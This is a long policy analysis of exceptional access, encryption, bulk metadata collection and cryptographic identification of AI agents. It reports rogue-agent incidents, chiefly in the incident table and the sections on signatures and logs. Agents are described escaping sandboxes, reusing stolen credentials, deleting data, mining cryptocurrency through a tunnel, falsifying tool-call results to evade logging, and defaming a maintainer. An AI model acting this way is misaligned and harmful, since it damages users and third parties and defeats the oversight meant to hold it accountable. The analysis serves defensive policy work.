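Confidential inference is probably the strongest case for exceptional access to agents. If a provider runs its models in hardware and can't read the data inside, it can no longer hand over a conversation in response to a warrant. A government could order the provider to keep the ability to read conversations, through a notice similar to the one Britain gave Apple.

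The provider would have trouble doing this for one suspect in secret. If it altered the software to copy one customer's conversation, that customer's device would not connect unless the provider added the altered version to its published list of approved software, where outside experts could find it. The simplest way to comply would be to withdraw the protection for every customer in that country, as Apple did with iCloud in Britain. Some people who meant harm would then switch to a downloaded model, which the order would not cover, while the remaining customers would lose their privacy.

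One opponent of exceptional access has already cited rogue agents in the dispute. *Senate committee review of Canada's Bill C-22* (2026) recounts that in October 2026 a senior researcher at Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, argued in the *Globe and Mail* that threats from AI had changed significantly since June. The researcher gave the escape of OpenAI's agents and their attack on Hugging Face as one example, and concluded that officials who expect companies to find safe ways of weakening security have misread the situation. On this view, agents are a reason to reject exceptional access because they are among the attackers who would look for it.

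A spokesperson for Canada's public safety minister told the same newspaper that the bill does not permit or force companies to build in a backdoor or a systemic weakness, according to *Senate committee review of Canada's Bill C-22*. The government's cyber security agency also expects standardised arrangements to be safer than today's voluntary and improvised ones. Neither answer addresses attackers that are good at finding keys, as OpenAI's agents were. A provider that kept keys for the police would have to protect those keys from agents at least as capable.

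## What do weaker encryption and wider metadata collection cost?

### How intruders reached the wiretap systems

CALEA has long required American telephone companies to maintain built-in systems for court-ordered wiretaps. In 2024, investigators found that the Chinese hacking group Salt Typhoon had broken into some of these systems. According to Nextgov's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024), the group had entered the networks of around 80 providers in the US and abroad, including AT&T and Verizon, and had accessed the communications of about 150 selected people.

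A senior FBI official told reporters that at two of the companies, the intruders had already explored other parts of the network before moving to the wiretap system and the devices around it. The intruders often targeted features of Cisco equipment, and many of the systems they breached lacked proper logs.

The FBI and CISA said in a joint statement in November 2024 that the intruders had stolen customers' call records, compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied some information that police had requested under court orders.

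Public evidence about Salt Typhoon suggests that the intruders entered carriers' networks by other means and then targeted the wiretap systems. That is a narrower claim than the one opponents of exceptional access often cite the case to prove, that access built for the police will also let in spies. Without CALEA, the intruders could still have stolen call records and listened to ordinary calls, because carriers handle both in readable form. The wiretap systems could also have revealed whom the US government was watching.

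The networks around those systems were known to be weak. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) describes a report, commissioned by CISA in 2022, that found "major structural vulnerabilities" in US telephone networks. CISA withheld the report from the public for four years. Senator Ron Wyden thinks that publishing it earlier would have given Congress time to impose security standards and prevent the hacks, though nobody can test that.

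The government has also had trouble protecting its own surveillance records. In February 2026, the FBI began investigating abnormal activity on a network it uses to manage wiretaps, according to Bloomberg Law's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026). The intruders, whom officials linked to China, got in through a commercial internet provider's vendor infrastructure, according to TechRepublic's *FBI Declares Surveillance System Breach a ‘Major Incident’* (2026). The system held the results of orders that let the FBI record whom a suspect calls or which websites the suspect visits, but not the content of those communications. Even without the content, a foreign intelligence service could use these records to learn whom the FBI was investigating.

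### The advice to encrypt

US officials responded to Salt Typhoon by recommending encryption. "Encryption is your friend," CISA's Jeff Greene told reporters on 3 December 2024, as quoted in Cooley's *Federal Law Enforcement Recommends Encrypted and Ephemeral Messaging* (2025). He reasoned that an intruder who intercepts encrypted data will find it very hard or impossible to read. The FBI, CISA and several foreign agencies also advised network engineers to encrypt traffic end to end as far as they could.

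Two weeks later, CISA published its *Mobile Communications Best Practice Guidance* (2024), written mainly for senior officials and politicians. Its first recommendation is to use only end-to-end encrypted communications, with Signal as an example. CISA also suggested encrypted DNS and Apple's Private Relay, which splits browsing traffic between two companies so that neither can easily link a person to a site. Both hide destinations from a carrier, and so from anyone monitoring agents from the carrier's network.

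The FBI still held its older position. On the same press call, one of its officials recommended "responsibly managed encryption", the bureau's term for encryption that a company can undo under a court order. Intruders in a carrier's network might also be unable to read messages encrypted this way, but the company that held the keys would become their next target.

### What an agent cannot read without the keys

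Encryption limits a rogue agent the same way it limits a spy. A company typically encrypts a database with one key, encrypts that key with a master key, and keeps the master key in a separate service or tamper-resistant device. An agent that copies the disk gets the encrypted data and the encrypted key but can't use either.

Even testing a billion billion keys a second, the agent would need about five trillion years on average to guess a 128-bit key. It has to find a copy of the key instead, or a flaw in the system, or somebody willing to decrypt the data.

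Encryption can protect passwords, backups and model weights. If an agent copied its own encrypted weights to an outside server without the key, it could not run them there. Moriarty and Morton warned that encrypting internal traffic may make intrusions harder to detect. But using TLS on a company's internal network also stops an agent on one compromised machine from intercepting passwords and other credentials that other machines send.

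Encryption protects data much less on a machine that is in use, because an agent that takes over a program can usually read what the program reads. Stolen credentials create a similar problem, since a storage system will decrypt a file for anyone who appears entitled to it.

Confidential computing can narrow this gap for model weights. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) recommends it to protect weights while a model is running. So the same protected hardware can stop a provider from reading a misused agent's conversation and stop a rogue agent with administrator rights from copying the model.

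### A store of keys as a target

Exceptional access would add another set of keys, and *Keys Under Doormats* warned in 2015 that whoever held them would become a target. Agents increase the number of capable attackers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents quickly found and reused other people's credentials. Agents with the same skills could expose millions of people by stealing from a key store.

Security agencies expect such skills to spread. In June 2026, the agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, said that frontier models would transform attack and defence within months. They expected advanced hacking capabilities to become broadly available within the year, according to CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away*. In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in *Cyber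 chief* that the country faced AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. It was particularly worried that AI would find and exploit weaknesses that organisations had left in place for years.

Neither of these forecasts concerns a key store. CISA's finding that attack frameworks mostly use familiar techniques suggests that agents will increase the number of attempts rather than introduce a new kind of attack. More attempts still matter for a key store, because it must never fail. If a key store had a 1% chance of a serious theft each year, the chance of at least one over 20 years would be about 18%. If agents raised the annual chance to 3%, the 20-year chance would be about 46%. Both annual figures are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones.

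### Whether isolation and audits would be enough

Supporters of access can reply that engineers know how to protect important keys. An operator could keep them in hardware with no internet connection, require two officials to approve each use, and send a record of every use to an auditor neither official controls. Software companies already guard signing keys that would let a thief send malicious updates to millions of devices. Defenders can also use AI to find flaws before attackers do.

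The Salt Typhoon hacks give this argument some support. Afterward, the agencies advised carriers to manage their devices from a completely isolated network and to log blocked traffic, according to Nextgov. Stricter separation might have stopped intruders in other parts of a carrier's network from reaching the wiretap systems.

In 2004 and 2005, intruders used the wiretap functions in Vodafone Greece's switches to tap about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. Prevelakis and Spinellis explain in *The Athens Affair* (2007) that Vodafone had received these functions in a software upgrade but had not installed the management system that would normally control and record their use. A proper audit might have exposed the tapping much sooner. The case shows that a company can have an access feature without the safeguards meant to accompany it.

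Well-funded companies can lose important keys too. In 2023, a Chinese group used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read email at 22 organisations, including US government departments. The US Cyber Safety Review Board later found that Microsoft still did not know how the group had obtained the key.

Safeguards also depend on rules staying in force. In January 2025, the US telecoms regulator, the FCC, ruled that CALEA requires carriers to secure their networks against intruders. EPIC (2025), a privacy group, told the FCC that it supported the ruling, as did staff from Public Knowledge and R Street. The FCC withdrew the ruling that November, calling it a misreading of the law and citing carriers' voluntary improvements.

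Speed is a harder problem, because a company may use a signing key only when it releases software, while thousands of police forces would make requests every day. Searches for agents would also be more urgent, since an agent can take over a network overnight. A key store needs an outside connection to respond within minutes, and one that stays offline until two officials arrive would often be too slow. Keeping keys offline therefore works best for investigations after an attack, such as opening a seized laptop, and worst for catching an agent during one.

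### AI-found weaknesses in cryptography

Encryption can be defeated through flaws in its mathematics as well as through access to keys. On 2 December 2026, the White House cyber office, the NSA and CISA announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, confirmed to journalists that the discovery was new and valid (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He declined to name the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer.

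This discovery is separate from the work Anthropic published on 30 November, which concerns lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind new standards meant to resist quantum computers. Outside cryptographers found no threat from that work to the cryptography in use.

*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects experts' guesses about the unpublished discovery. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, infers from the NSA's guidance that the discovery may be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that works on ordinary computers. Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that one such curve, P-256, was "broken", though cryptographers may use that word for any attack that is faster than the design should allow, even an impractical one. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thinks people are reading too much into the advisories.

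The guess matters because TLS often relies on elliptic curves to agree on keys and to prove a server's identity. Many browsers already combine a curve with a post-quantum method when agreeing on keys, so breaking the curve alone would not reveal the contents of those connections. A command-line program run by an agent has that protection only if both its software and the server support it.

The NSA told operators of the most sensitive government systems to move to post-quantum encryption faster, even though a weakness in encryption could make traffic readable to officials. According to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, it did so because adversaries are already storing encrypted data to decrypt later. Every month of delay adds to what they may eventually read. The NSA also told operators to find and remove several methods it does not approve for these systems, and suggested 3,072-bit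 RSA as a stopgap where they cannot yet upgrade. Paoletto, in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, lists eight companies that backed the faster move, including Apple, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

Nobody can restrict the use of a mathematical weakness in encryption to people with a warrant. Anyone who discovers it can use it, and if one company's model can find it, another model may too. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses and kept them secret to exploit them, but says only people with access to classified information can answer. A practical break could let a carrier read a harmful agent's traffic, but it could also let that agent read everyone else's traffic from any network it had entered.

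### What bulk telephone records achieved

Collecting metadata leaves encryption intact, but it harms civil liberties. The best-documented example is the NSA programme that obtained records of most calls in the US from telephone companies. The records contained numbers, times and durations, but no conversations. An analyst with reasonable suspicion about a number could look up its contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts.

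The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body, reviewed the programme in January 2014. It calculated how quickly such a search expands. If every number has 75 new contacts, the third step alone reaches

$$75^3 = 421{,}875$$

numbers, almost all belonging to people under no suspicion.

The board, which had access to classified records, found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation into a terrorist threat to the United States. It also knew of no previously unknown plot that the programme had directly helped to discover. In one case the programme had arguably helped identify an unknown suspect, who had sent money to a Somali militant group, but the FBI might well have found the suspect anyway.

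The board concluded by three votes to two that the programme lacked a sound legal basis and should end. The dissenting members thought that counting disrupted plots was too narrow a test, because the records could also show that a foreign plot had no American accomplices.

Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015 and left the records with the telephone companies, where the NSA could query them. That arrangement cost about $100 million over four years and gave the FBI unique information only twice, according to the board's 2020 review.

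A British review was more favourable to bulk powers. In 2016 David Anderson, then the independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, examined the intelligence agencies' use of bulk communications data and found a proven operational case for it. His team had security clearance and studied dozens of examples, so the American finding does not show that bulk metadata is always useless. The two reviews covered different programmes, and the British agencies used their data for counter-espionage and other work as well as counter-terrorism.

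Neither review tested anything like a search for agents. A scan of thousands of machines is more distinctive than a telephone call between two plotters, so network metadata might work better than telephone records did. The American result is still a reason not to assume that complete collection will reveal unknown threats, especially since investigators often got the same information the ordinary way, by asking a company for a known suspect's records.

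### Europe's limits on retention

European governments have generally relied on companies to store metadata in case the police need it. A 2006 EU directive required telephone and internet companies to keep everyone's metadata for six months to two years. The EU Court of Justice struck it down in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014) because it covered the whole population without adequate limits or safeguards. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), the court ruled out national laws that impose general retention to fight crime.

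The court has since allowed several exceptions, mainly in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) and a second ruling of the same name in 2024.

| What companies may have to keep | Purpose | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's traffic and location data | National security | A serious threat that is genuine and present or foreseeable; a time limit; review by a court or independent body |
| Traffic and location data for particular groups or places | Serious crime | Objective criteria and a time limit |
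| The IP addresses assigned to everyone's connections | Serious crime; other crime under stricter storage rules | A time limit; for other crime, storage that prevents detailed conclusions about private life |
| Specific data that a company already holds | Serious crime | An order to preserve the data for a limited time |
| Customers' identities | Crime in general | Access rules set by law |

Retained IP addresses could help investigators who have an attack's source address and need to know which customer was using it. They would help less if the attacking agent used Tor or a residential proxy.

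The 2020 ruling also covered automated analysis, which is closer to a search for unknown agents. Under French law, the government could require carriers to run software over their customers' metadata to detect possible terrorist threats. The court allowed this only during a serious threat to national security, with independent review. The software's criteria must be specific and reliable, and a person must check each match before the authorities act against anyone. Checking every match would be hard on a national network, where a classifier could raise more than a million false alarms a day.

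A government might argue during a major attack that rogue agents threaten national security. It could hardly make the same argument about every agent used for fraud, because the court ruled in 2022 that even particularly serious crime is not equivalent to a threat to national security.

The EU has been working on a replacement for the 2006 directive. The Commission consulted the public in the summer of 2025 and planned to propose new rules in 2026. In November 2025, a paper from the Council's presidency summarised what member states wanted. Many favoured broad rules that covered messaging services and required companies to keep data for about a year, and some wanted to cover VPN providers. If VPN companies had to keep connection records, investigators could more often trace an agent past the VPN's address, but the records would also cover everyone who used a VPN for privacy. The Parliament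 and member states would both have to agree to any new law, which would also have to satisfy the court.

### An agent's traffic is also its user's

An agent usually works for somebody, so its metadata reflects that person's concerns. If a user asks an agent to compare fertility clinics or find a divorce lawyer, the agent opens websites whose names an observer can often read. Li and colleagues recorded roughly 88 flows per question. At that rate, someone who asked 20 questions a day would generate around 640,000 connection records a year.

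Telephone metadata can be revealing at much lower volumes. For *Evaluating the Privacy Properties of Telephone Metadata* (2016), Mayer, Mutchler and Mitchell collected call and text records from 823 volunteers. One volunteer's calls with a cardiology practice, a laboratory, a pharmacy and a hotline for a heart monitor led them to infer a heart condition, which they confirmed. AgentPrint's results in guessing users' occupations suggest that agent traffic allows similar inferences, even when an observer sees mostly connections to one provider.

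Agents can also make the record misleading. An agent that researches a political movement for a student may open extremist pages the student never chose or read, and the carrier would log those visits under the household's connection.

A carrier cannot collect only the traffic of agents, because it first has to examine all the traffic to find them. That puts people who never use an agent under observation too, and some may change what they read. Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) found that traffic to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell abruptly after the Snowden disclosures. The timing fits a fear of being watched, though the study can't prove why each reader stayed away.

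### The case that metadata is less intrusive

Supporters of metadata collection point out that a log of connections contains no passwords, medical details or private conversations in the user's own words. A monitor can detect a port sweep without reading anyone's messages. Collecting metadata also leaves encryption intact, so someone who stole data from the monitor would not get the keys to everybody's messages.

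Courts have often accepted the distinction between content and metadata. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the US Supreme Court held that police did not need a warrant to record the numbers a person dialled. The EU Court of Justice partly accepted the distinction in *Digital Rights Ireland*, finding that the Data Retention Directive did not damage the essence of the right to privacy because it did not give access to the content of communications.

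Both courts have since become more cautious. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court generally required a warrant for a week or more of a phone's location records. In *Tele2 Sverige*, the EU court wrote that metadata can be no less sensitive than content, because it allows a detailed profile of a person. Much of the change is due to scale, since a year of connections can reveal an illness, a faith or an affair, far more than one dialled number does.

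Metadata is also much easier to search than conversations, and it can be valuable to thieves. The Record reported that the Salt Typhoon intruders stole vast amounts of data on where, when and with whom people communicated, but intercepted audio or text in only some cases. End-to-end encryption could have protected the audio and text, but the carriers would still have held records of their customers' calls and connections.

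How much metadata collection intrudes on privacy depends heavily on whose traffic it covers. A developer that records every connection from an isolated test cluster learns about its own agents and almost nothing about anyone's private life, so it can keep those records for months with little harm to civil liberties. A carrier that kept the same fields for every household would have a record of what millions of people had read, asked about and delegated to their agents.

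## Can cryptography make agents easier to identify?

If an agent identifies itself, a website doesn't have to guess from metadata what is visiting. Agents can do this with digital signatures. A signer uses a private key to compute a short code from a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message.

Websites have so far relied on weaker clues. A visiting program sends its name in a line of text called the user agent, but any other program can copy that line. An IP address is harder to fake, but cloud customers share addresses, and providers reassign them from one customer to another.

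### A signed request, step by step

In February 2024 the IETF published HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421), a general method for signing parts of a web request. Web Bot Auth applies it to automated visitors. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, the current IETF draft, set out how it works:

1. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one in a directory, normally at a fixed address on its own domain.
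2. For each request, the agent's software signs at least the name of the website and the address of the key directory. It also signs the times at which the signature starts and expires, and a fingerprint of the key.
3. The software adds three headers (lines of information that accompany the request). They contain the signature, a list of what it covers and the address of the directory.
4. The website fetches the directory over TLS, finds the right key and checks the signature. It keeps a copy of the directory for later visits. A company such as Cloudflare can do this on the site's behalf.
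5. The website decides whether to allow, limit or block the visitor.

The headers are part of the encrypted payload, so the website can identify the agent but a carrier can't.

A valid signature shows that the request came from someone who holds a key published at that address, but not who runs the agent, whether it is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. An operator with a bad reputation can also move to a new domain. Meunier and Major accept these limits because they designed the protocol for honest agents that want sites to recognise them.

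The minimum signature names the website but not the page or the content sent, so someone who obtained a copy could reuse it for a different request to the same site until it expired. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of at most 24 hours, and Cloudflare suggests about a minute, according to Rijo's *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (2026). An agent can also sign a fingerprint of the content, but the draft leaves this optional because most automated requests only fetch pages. Harmful requests often send something, such as malicious code or a false form, and for those a minimum signature is weak evidence of what the operator's agent sent.

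### Who signs in late 2026

Cloudflare proposed Web Bot Auth in May 2025. The IETF set up a working group that October and adopted the protocol as a group draft on 1 September 2026, so it is not yet a finished standard, but companies are already using it. Rijo lists OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore among the signers, and reports that Visa and Mastercard have built payment schemes for agents on the same foundation.

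Many requests from agents are still unsigned. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* says that the company signs only some requests from some of its agents, and advises websites to keep checking IP addresses as well. Meta began signing requests from its personal agent, Muse, around 12 October without announcing it. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Jérôme Segura of the bot-detection company DataDome noticed the change, but still saw relatively few signed requests from Meta.

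These signatures mostly identify a platform. Google's signed requests all carry the same name, and Amazon signs with one key for its whole service, though it plans separate keys for customers. If one customer's agent misbehaves, a website may have to choose between tolerating it and blocking everyone who uses that platform.

Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes agent identification as a problem of intermediaries that hide the user from the server. One answer is a hashed user ID, a scrambled code that lets a site act against a single account behind a shared agent. Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026) reports that a new coalition of unnamed members is taking the question of agent identity to the IETF.

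### Tying an agent to a responsible party

Researchers had already proposed more informative identifiers. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggested giving each agent a unique identifier that links its actions to its user, developer and deployer, with further details on an attached "agent card". *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposed giving an ID to each instance of a system, such as a single chat session. It compared this to an aircraft ID, which identifies a particular Boeing 747 and also leads to information about the model.

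A fingerprint of the model's weights would not identify an individual agent because, as *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out, all agents running the same release share it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which have meaning only within one organisation's systems, from global ones, which work across the internet. A victim would need a global identifier, and the agent's operator would need to be able to match it to local records.

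*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) describes how, in an incident, such IDs could connect sub-agents to the agent that created them and let someone stop one harmful agent without stopping the rest. The access tokens that many services use today can't link an agent's activity across different services. In July, a working ID would have given Hugging Face the name it lacked for about a week. But thieves can steal IDs, and attackers could use IDs to target particular agents and their users. Extending the system to all software may also be infeasible, so an agent could pass as an ordinary program.

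Companies have since deployed something much narrower than these proposals. The IETF draft *Registry and Signature Agent card* (June 2026) would standardise how operators describe their signing agents. Web Bot Auth itself does not authenticate users or record what they allowed an agent to do. Meunier and Major also advise against tying a key to an individual, because websites could use it to track that person.

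### Logs that somebody else can check

A signature on a web request covers one visit. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to everything an agent does through its tools. The company that provides the agent promises, for example, that it will email only people on a list, and backs the promise with a deposit in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that pays out under fixed rules.

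The agent's software then records every tool call. After the nth record, $T_n$, it computes

$$h_n = H(h_{n-1} \,\|\, H(T_n))$$

Here $H$ turns any data into a short fingerprint, and $\|$ joins two pieces of data. Each fingerprint depends on all the records before it, so nobody can change an old record without changing every later fingerprint. The software signs each fingerprint and sends it to the user. Before running a call, it also signs a description of the call, so the provider can't run it and then leave it out of the log.

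The log itself stays with the provider, because it may contain private data. If the user claims the agent broke a promise, an independent verifier compares the log with the signed fingerprints and applies the rule. A provider that fails to produce a matching log within three days loses the claim.

Hua and colleagues tested the rules on recorded runs from three sets of agent tasks. The rules detected a violation in 451 of the 709 runs that contained one, or 63.6%, and raised false alarms in 20 of 298 clean runs. They detected 399 of 427 successful attacks in AgentDojo, which tests prompt injection, but only 52 of 282 runs with violations in the other two sets, which test customer service and office work.

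Many misses occurred because the agent had asked for permission in ordinary conversation, which a fixed rule can't interpret. When Hua and colleagues changed the software to record permission and other details in a structured form, detection in those two sets rose from 18% to 59%. These figures depend on labels chosen by majority vote among three language models, which agreed with human reviewers on 51 of 60 sampled runs.

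Hua and colleagues also considered how such logs would have applied to nine reported incidents. They based their judgements on public accounts, since nobody ran the system on the original records.

| Incident | What the log could have flagged | What it needed or would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Replit's coding agent deleted a live database | A destructive call without permission | The provider had to list the database tool as destructive |
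| An OpenClaw agent deleted emails belonging to a safety director at Meta | Each unapproved deletion | Only the unapproved command, if the agent used a command line |
| A GPT-5.6 Sol sub-agent deleted a user's home folder | An unapproved command | Which files the command would delete |
| ROME opened a tunnel and mined cryptocurrency | The tunnel, if a tool recorded its destination | A tunnel opened from a command line; mining outside recorded tools |
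| OpenAI's agents left messages on a package server | Writing to the server, if the promise allowed only reading | Everything, if the promise only listed allowed destinations |
| An attacker tricked Grok into triggering a payment of about $150,000 | A payment to an unlisted recipient or above a limit | A record of the recipient and amount |
| The agent Lobstar Wilde sent a stranger tokens worth about $450,000 | The same | The same |
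| An OpenAI agent uploaded a workbook to a public file host | An upload to an unlisted host | Uploads made from within ordinary code |
| An agent published an attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code | Nothing | Whether a text is defamatory is a matter of judgement |

In four of the nine cases, the result depends on whether the agent used a specific tool or a general one, such as a command line. Agents that break into other systems often use a command line, so these logs, like other tool-call logs, are probably more useful for detecting a forbidden payment than for explaining an intrusion.

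The system also assumes that the provider installs the logging software honestly and that the agent can't alter it, which is a strong assumption if the agent is rogue. Hua and colleagues cite an investigation of the Hugging Face incident by METR and Redwood Research, which found that agents had altered what their tool calls returned in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed. Signed fingerprints show only that a record hasn't changed since the software signed it, not that it was true when signed.

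### Agents that do not sign

The main limitation of all these methods is that they identify only agents whose operators cooperate. A criminal who runs an agent on private hardware has no reason to sign its requests, register an ID or promise anyone a payout.

Whether cryptography helps identify a rogue agent depends on the route its requests take. If a platform automatically signs everything that leaves its hosted browser, it will also sign the requests of an agent that misbehaves there, so the website would know whom to contact. This could have helped with the improper form submissions that Anthropic found in its own records. But an agent that escapes its sandbox, or sends requests with a program it wrote itself, would leave no such signature.

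Stolen credentials are worse than a missing signature because they identify the wrong party. OpenAI's agents logged in with other people's credentials in July, and an agent could use a stolen signing key in a similar way. Web Bot Auth has no way to revoke a key immediately. The operator can remove the key from the directory, but each website will accept it until the site's saved copy of the directory expires, which takes a day in the draft's example.

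Some honest agents won't sign either. In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and businesses, Loosemore (2026) points out that an agent working in a customer's own browser may be indistinguishable from the customer. Loosemore recommends checking signatures where they exist, but also adding safeguards to the action itself, such as spending caps, a fresh confirmation step and a way to undo mistakes. These safeguards work whether a person, an honest agent or a rogue agent makes the request.

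### Treating unsigned automation as suspect

Supporters of signing can reply that it can help catch harmful agents indirectly. Once most legitimate agents sign, websites can examine the smaller group of unsigned agents more closely.

How well this works depends on how many legitimate agents sign. Suppose a share $\pi$ of agents are malicious, none of them sign, and a share $s$ of the harmless ones do. The malicious share of unsigned agents is then

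$$\frac{\pi}{\pi + (1-\pi)(1-s)}$$

If one agent in 1,000 is malicious, no malicious agents sign, and 90% of harmless agents do, about 1% of unsigned agents are malicious. That share rises to about 9% when 99% of harmless agents sign, and reaches half only when 99.9% do. So even with very wide adoption, most unsigned agents could be harmless. A missing signature may justify a lower rate limit or an extra check before a risky action, but not an assumption that the agent is malicious.

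The calculation also assumes that a website can tell unsigned agents from people. People don't sign their requests either, so if the website can't separate the two, the unsigned group includes every human visitor and the malicious share is much smaller. A harmful agent that behaves like a person would escape the extra scrutiny.

Agents have a reason to sign their requests. According to a presentation to the IETF group on reCAPTCHA, Google's bot-detection service, anti-abuse systems spend much of their effort on finding automation, which makes agents "guilty by association". But websites can't yet treat a missing signature as a warning, because many of Google's and Meta's own agents don't sign. Meunier and Major write that a website can't infer anything about the sender from an unsigned request, not even whether the sender is automated.

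### Who decides which signatures count

Anyone with a domain can publish a key, so the protocol doesn't need a central authority. But a website that receives a valid signature from an unfamiliar domain still has to decide whether to trust that domain. Most small sites will probably leave that decision to a company that maintains a list.

Cloudflare already runs such a programme. According to its *The age of agents*, a "signed agent" must generally act for an end user, come from a platform that signs its requests, and comply with Cloudflare's policy. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* objects that operators have to apply, reach a minimum volume of traffic, and risk removal if their traffic drops too low. It accepts that these requirements are useful quality control for Cloudflare's customers, but also calls them gatekeeping. Many websites could still treat a small developer's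 agent as unknown, even if the developer signs every request correctly.

People who don't use agents may also lose privacy. Mozilla (2026) reports that bots now solve CAPTCHAs faster and more reliably than humans, and that many websites instead ask visitors to provide an email address, log in or turn off their VPN. In *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026), Cloudflare expects more sites to require an account before they show anything. That would hurt dissidents and others who rely on anonymity, and give websites a more detailed record of what everyone else reads.

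### Proving something without giving a name

Anonymous credentials are meant to let websites check a fact about a visitor without identifying them. The visitor proves the fact, such as having solved a CAPTCHA, to an issuer and receives a token that other websites can check but can't trace back to the visitor.

One way to do this is a blind signature. The browser picks a random token $t$ and a random number $r$, and sends the issuer $H(t)\,r^e \bmod N$, where $e$ and $N$ form the issuer's public key. The issuer signs this with its private key $d$, which gives

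$$\left(H(t)\,r^e\right)^d \equiv H(t)^d\, r \pmod N$$

The browser divides out $r$ to get $H(t)^d$, a valid signature on a token the issuer has never seen. When the browser later shows the token to a website, the issuer can't match it to the original request, even with the website's help. Privacy Pass, an IETF standard based on this kind of cryptography, began in 2018 as a way to spare Tor users repeated CAPTCHAs.

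In June 2026 Cloudflare announced a more ambitious version, Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify. Mozilla describes a design in which a service that already knows a user, such as one the user pays to subscribe to, gives the browser an endorsement. The browser exchanges this for a credential containing a hidden counter. A website can raise or lower the counter according to the visitor's behaviour, but learns only whether the visitor is within its limit.

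PACT would show that a visitor has something that is hard to obtain in bulk, which is enough to stop one person from posing as thousands, but it would not strictly prove that the visitor is human. An agent could carry its user's credential, and the user would lose access if the agent misbehaved. The agent's operator could also vouch for it. Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet* argues that PACT doesn't cover agents that act with no person behind them, though Mozilla's second option, vouching by the operator, might include some of them if websites chose to trust the operator.

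Other projects do try to prove that each user is a unique person. World, which OpenAI's Sam Altman co-founded, scans people's irises and gives each person one credential. A second credential is harder to get than a second email address, but people have to trust a company with their iris scans. Spain's data protection authority temporarily stopped World from collecting such data in 2024.

A basic objection to all these schemes is that a credential shows who received it, not who is using it. People could sell theirs, and malware could use the ones on an infected machine. Issuers could respond by accepting only approved devices, but Mozilla opposes this because it would let a few manufacturers decide which hardware and software can use the web.

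PACT hides which service, or issuer, vouched for a visitor, so a website can't easily tell which issuers are careless and may accept only a few large ones. Mozilla suggests using encrypted statistics to score issuers without exposing users, but it has not finished the design. Websites might also start by offering token holders a smoother visit and later turn everyone else away. Cloudflare acknowledges that "infrastructure for proving properties can become infrastructure for requiring properties", but argues that the alternatives, such as logins and tracking, are worse.

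Anonymous credentials limit how many requests an agent can make, so they would also do little against an agent that needs only one request to cause harm, such as a login with a stolen password. They could, however, make it harder for an agent to invent many fake people, as one did in AISI's hacking test. If a person used an anonymous credential to direct an agent to do harm, the website could withdraw the credential without learning who that person was.
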